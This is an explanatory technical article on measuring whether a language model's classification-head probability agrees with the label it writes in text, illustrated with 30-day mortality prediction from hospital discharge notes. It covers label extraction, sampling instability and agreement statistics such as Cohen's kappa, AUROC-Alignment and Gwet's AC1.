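# Agreement between a language model's classification probabilities and the labels it states in text

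## What are the two outputs that the check compares?

The check compares the label a language model states in text with the probability it gives when classifying the same document. The model writes the label, usually after a paragraph of explanation, the way it writes any text, by repeatedly computing how probable each possible next word is and picking one according to those probabilities. The classification probability comes from a small added network, called the classification head, which calculates it from numbers inside the model. Some recent systems produce both outputs for the same document, so we can check whether they agree. In *CLSGen*, Yoon, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reported high agreement in their system and took this as a sign that both outputs come from one internal representation.

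One task is to predict from a hospital discharge note, the summary doctors write when a patient leaves, whether the patient will die within 30 days. The dataset gives each note a correct answer, called the gold label, which is 1 for death and 0 for survival. These labels are based on recorded dates of death, including Massachusetts death certificates for people who died outside hospital. Agreement between the two outputs is separate from accuracy, since the head and the text can both predict survival for a patient who dies.

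### How the note becomes a written label

The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). A label such as "1:death" takes several tokens. In CLSGen, the input is an instruction followed by the note, the question and the opening word "Reasoning:", with a limit of 7,040 tokens.

A language model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises one after another. There are usually 12 to 96 layers or more (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state. It held 512 numbers in the original transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and holds 16,384 in the largest Llama 3.1 model. Each layer uses a mechanism called attention to mix into a token's vector a weighted sum of information from earlier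 tokens, but never from later ones. A hidden state near the top of the note therefore cannot reflect a diagnosis three pages later. Only a hidden state at the last token of the input can combine information from the whole note and the question.

The language-modelling head turns hidden states into text. It takes the top layer's hidden state at the latest token and multiplies it by a large matrix, which gives one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax converts the scores *u* into probabilities that sum to one:

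P(token *i*) = exp(*uᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*uⱼ*)

The program then picks a token, either the most probable one ("greedy" decoding) or a random draw from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. In CLSGen, this loop produces an explanation of the patient's prospects and then a closing line such as "Classification: 1:death". A parsing rule extracts the class from that line as the stated label. Because each token becomes input for the tokens that follow, the model's input when it generates the label includes its own explanation.

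### How the note becomes a probability

The other route is much shorter. The classification head takes a single hidden state, **h**, at the last token of the input, before the model has written a word of explanation. In the simplest design the head multiplies each number in **h** by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant to get a score *z*, and passes the score through a sigmoid:

*z* = **w**·**h** + *b*,  *p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*))

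A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of −0.8 gives about 0.31. Some heads compute one score per class and apply a softmax, as in the general formula that *AuthentiGPT* (Guo and Yu, 2023) gives for classifiers built on language models. With two classes, the softmax equals the sigmoid of the difference between the scores. The head in CLSGen has an extra hidden layer of 2,048 units, so it can pick up patterns that a weighted sum would miss.

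The class that the head predicts has no verbal meaning. The head would work just as well if the dataset coded death as 0 and survival as 1. *Exploring Ordinality in Text Classification* (Kasa, Goel and colleagues, 2024) points out that ordinary classifier training treats labels only as numbers, while a model that writes its label can use what the words mean and how they relate. When the model writes "death", the word links the label to everything in its training that involved dying.

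To compare a probability with a word, someone has to choose a threshold, the probability above which the head's output counts as the positive class. Suppose the head gives our note 0.31. At a threshold of 0.5 that counts as "alive", and at 0.25 it counts as "death". The usual choice is 0.5, but according to university lecture slides on *logistic regression*, this assumes that both kinds of error are equally serious, which is hard to believe of a missed death and a false alarm. Death is also rare in the 30-day task, where it is the gold label for only 302 of the 7,505 development notes, about 4 per cent. A patient at 0.31 therefore has nearly eight times the average risk but still counts as a predicted survivor at a threshold of 0.5.

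### Three quantities called the model's "internal probability"

Researchers use "internal probability" to mean the output of a classification head, the output of a probe, or the probability of the label token itself. These three outputs result from different training and are usually computed at different positions in the text.

| Quantity | Who trains it, and when | Labels | Token where it is taken |
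|---|---|---|---|
| Classification head | The system's builders, together with the model | Gold labels for the task | A fixed one; in CLSGen, the last input token |
| Probe | An investigator, afterwards, with the model's weights unchanged | Any labels the investigator chooses | Any token, at any layer |
| Label-token probability | Nobody separately; it comes from the language-modelling head | Only the texts that trained the model | The token just before the label |

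CLSGen trains its classification head by minimising the sum of two errors, the language-modelling head's error in predicting a target text and the classification head's error in predicting the gold label. Both errors adjust the same small matrices, which are added to the model's attention layers while the original weights stay frozen (a technique called LoRA). Another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, wrote the target texts, with up to five tries at each note. Yoon and colleagues kept the first well-formed explanation whose verdict matched the gold label and dropped the note if there was none. Every target text therefore ends in the gold label, so both heads learn from the same answers.

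A probe has the same form as a simple head, but it is trained after the model is finished. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, fitted logistic regressions (the weighted sum and sigmoid above) to hidden states from a single layer and token, and tested them on types of logical argument absent from the probe's training data. The meaning of a probe's probability depends on the labels used to train it. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), each of 444 programming tasks yields a vector of 2,560 numbers per layer at the last input token, and the label records whether the model's first attempt passed the tests. A probability of 0.8 from that probe is a forecast of whether the model will succeed, not an answer to the programming question itself.

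The label-token probability needs no added network. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate it with the unfinished sentence "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:". One computes the probability that the next token is "positive", computes the same for "negative", and takes the larger. In our example the place to do this is right after "Classification:", where the competing tokens are "1" and "0". If one ignores the rest of the vocabulary and rescales the two probabilities to sum to one, the probability of "1" becomes

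*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m*)),  with *m* = *u*₁ − *u*₀

The label margin *m* is the difference between the logits for "1" and "0". Each logit is a weighted sum of the hidden state, so the margin is too, and the rescaled label-token probability has the same form as a simple classification head. Only the source of the weights differs. A head or a probe gets its weights from fitting class labels, while the margin's weights are the difference between the weights the model already uses to compute the two logits.

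The label-token probability describes the stated label only if evaluators measure it where the model is about to write that label. They often measure it at the first token of the reply, which may not be the label. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, used opinion-survey questions to compare the most probable option letter at the first token with the answer in the full reply. The two differed in up to 66.2 per cent of cases for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13.3 per cent for the largest, partly because the models opened with a pleasantry or refused to answer. The problem persists in newer models. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, scored five permitted numbers at a point where Qwen3-4B was about to write an answer letter instead. The five numbers together typically held about one part in 10¹⁵ of the probability, but they still look like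 a proper distribution when rescaled to sum to one. The choice of tokens matters too, since "Yes" and "yes" are different entries in the vocabulary. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) describes a run of 9,000 yes/no questions in which the model always answered with a token from one pair while the scoring rule compared a different pair.

These quantities can differ widely on the same inputs. Villuri and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid, and asked for YES or NO. It answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50 per cent and its answers carried no information about validity. Yet the label margin was higher for a randomly chosen valid conclusion than for a randomly chosen invalid one 89 per cent of the time. For a probe on a middle layer, the figure was 96 per cent. The model always answered YES because every margin was on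 the YES side of zero, the cut-off that greedy decoding uses. Moving the cut-off to a fitted value raised accuracy to 81 per cent. In the 8-billion-parameter model of the same family, the figures for the margin and the probe were nearly equal, at 98 and 99 per cent, so the gap in one model is a poor guide to the gap in another.

### Why the head's probability need not be what the text relies on

The head's output goes only to the user. If the head were deleted after training, the model would still write the same explanation and the same label, given the same random draws. The design therefore gives no reason to treat the head's 0.31 as the model's real estimate and the written label as a report of that estimate.

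The hidden state that feeds the head is a harder case, because the text route might use it too. Whether it does depends on the layer. Attention at a later token uses the states that earlier tokens had one layer below. No layer sits above the top one, so during writing, the top-layer state at the last input token is used only to choose the first word of the explanation. If the head reads that state, the label tokens, a paragraph later, do not use the same vector directly. They draw on lower-layer states, both at that token and at every token of the note. Those states may well contain the same information, but this would have to be tested by experiment.

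Training does not settle the matter either, because it rewards a head for predicting the gold label from whatever in the hidden state helps. The same is true of probes. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that predicts a collapsed lung from a model's hidden state after the model has processed a chest X-ray. Many of the positive images also show a chest drain, the tube that treats the condition. When the positives were limited to patients without a drain, the chance that the probe ranked a positive image above a negative one fell from 0.79 to 0.60 for a model called Lingshu. That subset had only 92 images, and the figure was 0.85 on a second dataset, where radiologists had outlined the collapsed lung. The probe evidently used signs of both the drain and the disease, which its probability alone would not have revealed.

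A model can also fail to use information that its hidden state contains. *RepProbe* (2026) tests whether video models can count repeated actions. A linear probe on the final hidden state recovered the count far more accurately than the model's answers did, although the language-modelling head is also a linear map applied to the same state. The answers clustered on a few numbers regardless of the true count.

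I think joint training gives a fair reason to expect the two verdicts in a system like CLSGen to share a basis, because training on both errors adjusts the same matrices and both routes learn from the same gold labels. But the head's probability alone isn't enough to measure that shared basis.

### A stated label is not a stated confidence

A model can also write how confident it is in its stated label, such as "I am 90% sure". This number is not always the probability of the class that the head scores. If the model writes "0:alive" and adds that it is 90% sure, the matching probability of death is 0.10, so comparing the 90% directly with the head's output would suggest a false conflict. The stated confidence also differs from the label token's probability, because the model may write "90" after a label whose token had a probability of 0.6 or 0.99.

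The agreement check compares the head's probability with the label the model states in text. It doesn't use stated probabilities, which Yoon and colleagues used only as a baseline. For that baseline, they asked the original model, without their training, for the chance of death as a whole number from 0 to 100. Those numbers ranked a patient who died above one who survived 66 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for the trained head. Training accounts for an unknown part of that difference.

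### Why anyone runs the check

The model's classification head produces a probability, such as a 0.82 risk of death, and its language-modelling head produces a paragraph that ends in a label. Nothing in the design forces the two to match. A doctor who sees the 0.82 will want to know why, but a paragraph that describes a stable patient and ends in "0:alive" doesn't explain it. The paragraph may even do harm if the doctor takes its reassuring description as an explanation of the number.

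A user therefore needs at least matching verdicts before treating the paragraph as an explanation of the number, but a match does not guarantee that it is one. For example, both verdicts could be "death" when the paragraph cites kidney failure but the head's score depends mostly on the patient's age.

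## How is the check run, and what can distort it before anything is counted?

The check needs cases that were not used in training, with the model's classification probabilities and stated label recorded for each one. For the discharge notes, it runs as follows.

1. Fix the settings on development cases: the prompt, the head's threshold, the maximum length of the reply, the rule for extracting the label and the rule for replies that contain no label. Leave the test cases alone until all of these are final.
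2. Run the model on a test note and record the head's probability at its usual token, which in CLSGen is the last token of the input.
3. Let the model continue from the same input, and save the whole reply.
4. Extract the stated label without looking at the head's probability.
5. If the reply contains no label, apply the rule from step 1 and write down the cause.
6. Enter the probability, the thresholded verdict and the stated label side by side, one row per note.

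The pairing in step 6 is essential because the totals can match even when the verdicts for individual patients do not. For example, the head and the text could each predict 300 deaths, but for entirely different patients.

Using development cases to choose a model can also influence the result. Yoon and colleagues saved a version of CLSGen after each pass through the training data and kept the one with the highest sum of three standardised scores. Two of these scores measured agreement between the head and the text, so the choice partly favoured versions whose outputs agreed. The test result is still a fair estimate for the chosen version because the test notes were separate.

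### Replies without a label

CLSGen's replies are limited to 384 tokens, so if the explanation uses them all, the reply stops before the line that begins "Classification:". Such truncation is common elsewhere. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), seven models gave scores from 1 to 10, and over half of each model's extraction failures were either replies cut off before the score or scores written in words. Extraction can also fail when a model repeats the same text endlessly. This explained most of the cases in *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction* (2025) where a rule found nothing to extract from a model's reply about a clinical note.

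How the check handles replies without a readable label can change the result by several percentage points. Suppose the model answers 1,000 notes, 900 replies contain a readable label, and 855 of those labels match the head's prediction.

| Rule for the 100 missing labels | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Drop them | 855 / 900 = 95.0% |
| Count them as disagreements | 855 / 1,000 = 85.5% |
| Assign a label at random | about 905 / 1,000 = 90.5% |
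| Count them as agreements | 955 / 1,000 = 95.5% |

If the model had written a label every time, agreement would have fallen between the values in the second and fourth rows. Dropping the missing cases gives a figure close to the upper limit. That is harmless if the 100 notes resemble the other 900, but there is some reason to doubt this. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports that its parser succeeded on 98.7 per cent of replies, and that 47 per cent of the failures contained several contradictory answers. A note that leads the model to write both "0:alive" and "1:death" is probably a hard one, where the head is also more likely to differ from whatever label the model would have settled on. The paper excludes such replies from its accuracy figures on the ground that they reflect real faults in the model, not the parser. For an agreement check, this seems to me a reason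 to keep them in, because a user who receives a probability but no usable label has not received two matching outputs.

Other published rules also have side effects. *ABCD* (2026) assigns a random answer when extraction fails. With two classes, a fair random label matches the head half the time whatever the head predicts, so this rule pulls agreement towards 50 per cent. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) describes retries for 2,855 of 36,998 predictions, nearly 8 per cent. A retry replaces the missing label with one from a second attempt, so the final table does not show that the first attempt failed unless the investigator also reports the number of retries.

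The valid-parse rate, the share of replies from which the rule gets a usable answer, should therefore be reported with every agreement figure. It was about 87 per cent for the untrained model on the 30-day task and 99.9 per cent for CLSGen. A single average may not be enough, because a moderate figure can hide near-total parsing failure under one wording of the question. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, asked models for a numerical confidence after each answer and varied the wording of the original question. For Mistral-7B, one wording reduced the parse rate to 0.2 per cent on a sentiment task and 0.6 per cent on a news task. With three other wordings, the rate ranged from 29 to 100 per cent across the five datasets.

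Parse rates by class also matter when one class is rare. If 1 per cent of the 7,505 development notes produced no label, those 75 notes could include up to about a quarter of the 302 deaths. The head gives a probability for every note, so an investigator can report the parse rate separately for notes the head classifies as "death" and as "alive".

### Errors in extracting the label

A high parse rate doesn't guarantee correct labels. A rule that looks for "1:death" after "Classification:" would extract "death" from "Classification: 1:death is unlikely, so 0:alive". With two classes, each such error flips the label. If the extractor flips a fraction *e* of labels at random and the true agreement is *A*, the measured agreement is

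*A*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *A*)*e*

An error rate of 5 per cent thus turns a true agreement of 95 per cent into 90.5 per cent.

Extraction rules fail worst when the prompt changes and the rule does not. Karmakar and Chatterjee found this fault in their own software, which marked a multiple-choice answer correct only if the reply, or its last non-empty line, began with the right letter. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, five models averaged 14 per cent on science questions with four options, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A rule that searched the same replies for phrases such as "Final answer: X" gave an average of 76 per cent. In an agreement check, such an error would look like a conflict between the classification head and the text.

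Most marking errors can come from replies that parse successfully. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) compared rule-based marking with reference verdicts for 36 models on 15 tasks. The reference verdicts came from a large language model and matched those of human annotators 97.5 per cent of the time. The rules underestimated Qwen-3 32B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 23.8 percentage points, and parsing failures accounted for only half a point of this. The rest came from answers that the rules extracted but failed to match with the reference answer, often because the extracted answer was too wordy. Using a second model only when parsing failed therefore raised the share of correct markings on multiple-choice tasks only from 88.8 to 90.5 per cent, compared with 97.7 per cent when the second model marked every reply.

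That second model, called a judge, interprets the first model's output. A judge can handle unusual phrasing, but its accuracy varies widely. In the same comparison, a Qwen-3 judge with 0.6 billion parameters was right about 50 per cent of the time on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, while the 14-billion version was right 98.6 per cent of the time. Training on a few examples can matter more than size. Wang and colleagues, who compared first tokens with full replies on opinion surveys, also tested ways of extracting the answer from those replies. Simple string matching was right 55 per cent of the time, and an untrained 7-billion-parameter judge only 35 per cent. The judge reached 96 per cent after training on 80 hand-labelled replies and 99 per cent after 1,000.

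Judges can also make errors that rules cannot. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) describes model-based extractors that overlook contradictory answers, or solve the question themselves instead of reporting the reply's answer. Solving the question is worse than random error for an agreement check because it can inflate agreement. A judge that reads the discharge note may predict death for the same reasons as the head does, and record "death" for a reply that gave no definite answer. The simplest protection is to show the judge only the reply, which may reduce accuracy only slightly. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained their judge without the question, its accuracy fell by 0.4 points on multiple-choice tasks and not at all on mathematics, but by 5 points on tasks that involve finding an answer in a passage.

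The judge also needs a way to report that a reply contains no label. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, gave their extractor separate classes for refusals, "I do not know" and replies that reject all the options. Without such classes, an extractor has to assign every reply to one of the permitted answers, so the record doesn't show which replies had no label.

### The explanation between the two verdicts

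The model writes its whole explanation between producing the head's probability and stating the label, and each word takes another pass through the model's layers. The text route therefore uses more computation to reach a verdict. It also has more chances to go wrong, since an early sentence about a stable patient can sway everything that follows. If the two verdicts differ, they may never have had a common basis, or they may have started with one before the explanation changed one of the verdicts.

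An investigator can estimate this effect by generating a second label without an explanation. The investigator places "Classification:" directly after the input, so that the model writes its label immediately, and then compares the head's prediction with both labels. If the head matches the immediate label more often than the label written after the explanation, the explanation accounts for some of the disagreement. The comparison is imperfect for CLSGen because its training texts always put the explanation first.

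More computation doesn't always mean a better verdict. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that letting judges reason before they answered did not improve their accuracy.

### Probabilities taken at the first token

When a model has no classification head, investigators use the probability of the label token instead. They often take this probability at the first token of the reply, which adds its own distortion.

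Two studies from 2024 measured how often the most probable option letter at the first token differs from the answer in the full reply. Both asked instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests, to answer MMLU questions with a single letter. Wang and colleagues tested the Mistral and Llama models below, and the Gemma figure comes from *Look at the Text*.

| Model | Different answers on MMLU |
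|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% |

Gemma usually began its reply with "Answer:", so the letter came at the third token, while the Llama 2 models began with a space. Taking the probabilities from these later positions made them slightly more stable when the questions were perturbed, but they were still less stable than the text answers. The prompt could also distort only the first-token result. When the instructions for an opinion survey included a sample reply ending in "Answer: C", the first-token answer for Llama 2 70B was C about 85 per cent of the time, while the answers in its full replies were spread much more evenly.

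The problem persists in newer models. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) measured how often the most probable first token was a permitted letter. On MMLU the figure was 85.9 per cent for Qwen-2-7B, 10.7 per cent for Phi-4 and 9.5 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, the model on which CLSGen is built. The letters can still be in the right order beneath a more probable word such as "The", so these figures are not mismatch rates. Even when the first token is a permitted letter, it may not be the model's answer, because "A" may be the first word of "A possible answer could be C".

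One remedy was to write the opening of the model's reply, ending in "my answer is:", and take the probability at the next token. This raised the share of permitted letters to 99.3 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B but only to 41.2 per cent for Phi-4, so researchers need to test the remedy on each model.

Guo and colleagues proposed adding up the probabilities of the permitted tokens before rescaling them, a test that needs no gold labels. In their forecasting task, a prepared opening raised the median total from below one half to above it on all nine models they scored. A low total is a warning, but it doesn't prove the probabilities are useless. In a separate test on trivia questions, "True" and "False" together had less than one ten-millionth of the probability on the median question, but their relative probabilities ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 86 per cent of the time, averaged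 over three Qwen3 models.

A trained classification head avoids this particular problem, because its output is a probability of death whatever word the model writes next.

### How far the text agrees with itself

If the program draws tokens at random, the same note can produce "death" in one reply and "alive" in the next. Suppose 70 per cent of replies to a note say "death". Two replies then agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The head gives the same probability every time, so if it predicts "death", it matches 70 per cent of replies, which is more than a second reply would match on average. No head can do better on this note, however closely it is connected to the text.

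The investigator can work out this ceiling by generating at least two replies per note. If *s* is the chance that two replies to a note agree, the best possible agreement between a fixed verdict and one reply is

*m* = (1 + √(2*s* − 1)) / 2

For a whole dataset, the ceiling lies between the average of *s* and the value that the formula gives for that average. If pairs of replies agree 85 per cent of the time, the ceiling is between 85 and 92 per cent. It is lowest when a few notes get each label half the time and the rest always get the same label, and highest when every note is slightly unstable. A head that matches the text in 88 per cent of cases might therefore be doing as well as any head could, so the check should start by measuring how often the text replies agree with each other.

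Instability on this scale is common. In *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (2026), three models each classified the arguments three times and, depending on the model, gave the same label in all three runs for 81.1 to 89.1 per cent of them.

Greedy decoding (a "temperature" setting of 0) removes most of this variation, but not all of it. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), two identical reruns at temperature 0 matched on 96.7 and 93.3 per cent of outcome labels. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that 94 per cent of scores were identical across three runs for Claude Haiku 4.5.

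Greedy decoding also hides how close a verdict was. A note for which 51 per cent of sampled replies say "death" can produce the same label on every greedy run, and that label may be "alive", because greedy decoding follows a single explanation instead of averaging over many. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) describes running each police incident log five times at a temperature of 0.7 to expose cases near the boundary between labels. For the agreement check, an investigator can sample ten replies per note, compare the head with the majority label and report the size of the majority. Yoon and colleagues used a ten-run majority for one of their baselines and left out unreadable replies, so some majorities may rest on fewer than ten votes.

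Repeated runs with one prompt still understate how much the stated label can vary. *Historical Backtesting* compares reruns with rewordings using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Identical reruns scored between 0.90 and 0.95. A reworded prompt with the same meaning scored about 0.7 against the original, and replacing the label names with neutral codes lowered the score to about 0.56, although the definitions stayed the same. Changing the prompt can also shift the head's probability, which is computed from a hidden state that depends on the whole input. An agreement figure therefore applies only to one prompt and one set of label names, and even changing "1:death" to "1" calls for a new check.

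## Which statistics measure agreement, and what does each one miss?

A threshold converts the head's probability for each note into a label, "death" or "alive". Out of *n* notes, *a* is the number labeled "death" by both the head and the text, *b* the number labeled "death" only by the head, *c* the number labeled "death" only by the text, and *d* the number labeled "alive" by both. Three common measures of agreement are calculated from these four counts. A fourth, AUROC-Alignment, uses the head's probabilities without a threshold.

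### Measures that need a threshold

Raw agreement is the share of notes on which the two verdicts match:

*A* = (*a* + *d*) / *n*

When one class is common, two verdicts will match most of the time by chance. If the head and the text each flag 10 of 1,000 notes as deaths, and 6 of those flags fall on the same notes, they agree on 992 notes, but they would agree on about 980 by chance.

| | Text: death | Text: alive | Total |
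|---|---|---|---|
| Head: death | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Head: alive | 4 | 986 | 990 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Raw agreement is 99.2 per cent (992 of 1,000 notes). It would still be 98.0 per cent if the head and the text had flagged entirely different patients, because neither would have flagged the other 980 notes.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If the head flags a share *h* of the notes and the text a share *t*, two unrelated verdicts would agree on a share *E* of them, and kappa measures how far the actual agreement exceeds *E*:

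*E* = *ht* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *t*),  κ = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

Here *E* is 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9802, so kappa is 0.0118 / 0.0198, or about 0.60.

Agreement on the positive class leaves out the notes that both verdicts call "alive":

positive agreement = 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*)

In the example, agreement on the positive class is 12 / 20 = 0.60, with only 6 of the head's 10 flags matched in the text. Agreement on the negative class, 2*d* / (2*d* + *b* + *c*), is 0.996. Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed in 1990 that researchers report both figures, according to Shankar and Bangdiwala's *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (2014).

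It is no accident that kappa and positive agreement nearly coincide here. Written in terms of the four counts, kappa is

κ = 2(*ad* − *bc*) / [(*a* + *b*)(*b* + *d*) + (*a* + *c*)(*c* + *d*)]

When *d* is far larger than the other counts, it cancels from the top and bottom of kappa's formula, leaving the formula for positive agreement. For a rare outcome, kappa therefore measures roughly how far the two sets of flags overlap. With balanced classes, the two measures differ. If the head and the text each flag half the notes at random, positive agreement is 0.5 but kappa is 0.

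Positive agreement and kappa both hide the direction of disagreement. Suppose the head flags 10 notes and the text flags 40, with 8 in common. The shared notes make up 80 per cent of the head's flags but only 20 per cent of the text's. Positive agreement is 0.32 and kappa is 0.31, but neither shows that 32 of the 34 disagreements are deaths that only the text predicts. The unequal totals also limit kappa. Even if all 10 of the head's flags had a match, kappa would be only 0.39. Cohen recommended dividing kappa by this maximum, which would give 0.79 here, but Silveira and Siqueira (2022) write in *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* that researchers have largely forgotten this advice. A low kappa can therefore result from a badly placed threshold as well as from a real difference between the verdicts.

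### AUROC-Alignment

Yoon and colleagues introduced AUROC-Alignment to avoid the choice of a threshold. Take every pair of notes in which the text says "death" for one and "alive" for the other. AUROC-Alignment is the share of these pairs in which the head gives the higher probability to the "death" note, with ties counting as half. If the text calls *n*₁ notes "death" and *n*₀ "alive", the formula is

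AUROC-Alignment = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ tied pairs) / (*n*₁ × *n*₀)

The result is 1 if every "death" note ranks above every "alive" note, and about 0.5 if the head's probabilities are unrelated to the text. It depends only on the order of the probabilities, so it would not change if every probability fell to a tenth of its value. A perfect score can therefore accompany a kappa of 0, as in these 100 cases:

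| Head's probability | Text: positive | Text: negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 90 |

All 900 pairs are in the right order, so AUROC-Alignment is 1.0. At a threshold of 0.5, however, the head flags nobody, so raw agreement is 90 per cent, the level expected by chance, and kappa is 0. At a threshold of 0.2, the verdicts match in every case and kappa is 1.

Yoon and colleagues treat this sensitivity to the threshold as a defect of kappa. They point out that the threshold that maximises one measure may not maximise another, and that a threshold tuned on a small development set may not suit the test set. That is a good reason to report AUROC-Alignment, but not to discount kappa. A doctor who sees a 30 per cent risk next to the word "death" may well think the two contradict each other, and this can happen even when the ranking score is 1.0.

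When flags are rare, AUROC-Alignment can also be high even though the head's flags and the text's flags overlap poorly at every threshold. For example, the text might flag 10 of 1,000 notes, and the head might rank all 10 just below 20 notes that the text labels "alive". Each flagged note still outranks 970 of the 990 "alive" notes, so AUROC-Alignment is 0.98. At the best possible threshold, the head flags 30 notes to catch those 10, and kappa is only 0.49. CLSGen scored 0.98 on AUROC-Alignment and about 0.61 on kappa in the 30-day task.

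AUROC-Alignment is undefined if the text always states the same label, because there are no pairs of items with different labels to compare. This would happen with the small Qwen3 model that answered YES to all 1,200 logic questions. Kappa is then 0 if the head's verdicts vary, and undefined if they all match the text's label.

### Kappa as the probability of copying

A kappa of 0.60 is hard to interpret because it isn't a share of any set of cases. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) proves a result that gives it a concrete meaning. The paper uses kappa to compare whether image classifiers and people got each answer right or wrong, but the result holds for kappa in general.

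Suppose the text copies the head's verdict with probability *q*. Otherwise it picks a verdict at random, with the same class frequencies as the head. The two verdicts always agree when the text copies, and agree with probability *E* when it doesn't, so

*A* = *q* + (1 − *q*)*E*

Subtracting *E* gives *A* − *E* = *q*(1 − *E*), and dividing by 1 − *E* gives κ = *q*, so kappa equals the copying probability. In the example with 10 flags each, the agreement is what we would expect if the text label were copied from the head on 60 per cent of notes and chosen independently of it on the rest.

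When the class frequencies differ, kappa equals *q* multiplied by a correction factor. If *P*(*y*) is the share of cases that the copied verdict puts in class *y*, and *Q*(*y*) is the share for the verdict that does the copying, the factor is

*f* = (1 − Σ *P*(*y*)²) / (1 − Σ *P*(*y*)*Q*(*y*))

The factor *f* depends on which verdict is the copy. In the example, the head flags 10 notes, the text flags 40, and 8 notes are flagged by both. If the text copies the head, *f* is 0.40 and the copying probability is 77 per cent. If the head copies the text, *f* is 1.56 and the probability is 20 per cent. Both accounts fit the same table and the same kappa of 0.31. The factor equals 1 if the copied verdict splits the cases evenly between the classes, so Klein and colleagues recommend test sets on which the reference verdict is evenly split.

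The proof assumes copying and derives kappa from it, so a kappa value doesn't show that the model copies. A head and a text that each predict death for patients with metastatic cancer would match often, even if neither verdict depended on the other. "Copies 60 per cent of the time" is therefore only a way to picture the size of the agreement.

### How precise the figures are

A different sample of notes would give a different kappa. Klein and colleagues estimate this uncertainty with the bootstrap, a method that treats the sample as if it were the whole population. For 400 notes, the steps are:

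1. Draw 400 rows at random from the table of results, putting each row back after drawing it, so that some notes appear twice and others not at all. Keep each note's two verdicts together.
2. Calculate kappa for the new sample.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results.

The same procedure works for positive agreement and AUROC-Alignment, provided the row also contains the head's probability.

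In simulations with a true kappa of 0.5, Klein and colleagues found that the interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 cases, so a reported value of 0.5 could plausibly mean anything from 0.4 to 0.6. They suggest at least 1,000 cases as a rule of thumb. The intervals were wider when both classifiers were almost always right or almost always wrong, which corresponds to a rare class in an agreement check. In the example with 1,000 notes and 10 flags from each source, the interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.8 because only 14 notes have a flag from either source, and the other 986 add almost nothing to the precision of kappa.

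Small samples with a rare class also bias the bootstrap downwards. If the head flags 4 of 400 notes, about 2 per cent of the resampled sets contain none of those 4. In those sets the head gives every note the same verdict, so kappa is 0 however well the verdicts matched in the original data.

These intervals matter most when someone compares two systems. Klein and colleagues recalculated a well-known ranking of 52 vision models by how closely their errors matched those of people. People still matched each other better than the models matched people, so the broad conclusion held, but every model's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking. A ranking of two versions of a language model by agreement could easily be just as unreliable.

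### The dispute over kappa when one class is rare

Critics object that kappa can be close to zero even when two raters agree on almost everything. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives an example with 125 people. Two raters both report a trait in 118 of them and disagree about the other 7. They agree in 94.4 per cent of cases, but kappa is about −0.02.

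Gwet traces the problem to how common the trait is. Suppose two raters make mistakes independently, and each is right 95 per cent of the time whether or not a person has the trait. They then agree on 90.5 per cent of cases, however common the trait is. But kappa, by Gwet's formula, is 0.81 if half the people have the trait, 0.40 if 4 per cent do and 0.14 if 1 per cent do. Because the raters are equally accurate in all three cases, Gwet concludes that kappa overestimates chance agreement when a trait is very rare or very common.

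Gwet's alternative, AC1, has the same form as kappa but a different value for chance agreement. It assumes that a rater is certain about some cases and flips a coin for the rest, and it counts an agreement as chance only if at least one rater flipped a coin. Raters who flip a coin agree half the time. Nobody can observe how often they do so, so Gwet approximates it by 4π(1 − π), where π is the average share of positive verdicts. Chance agreement is half of that:

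AC1 = (*A* − *G*) / (1 − *G*),  *G* = 2π(1 − π)

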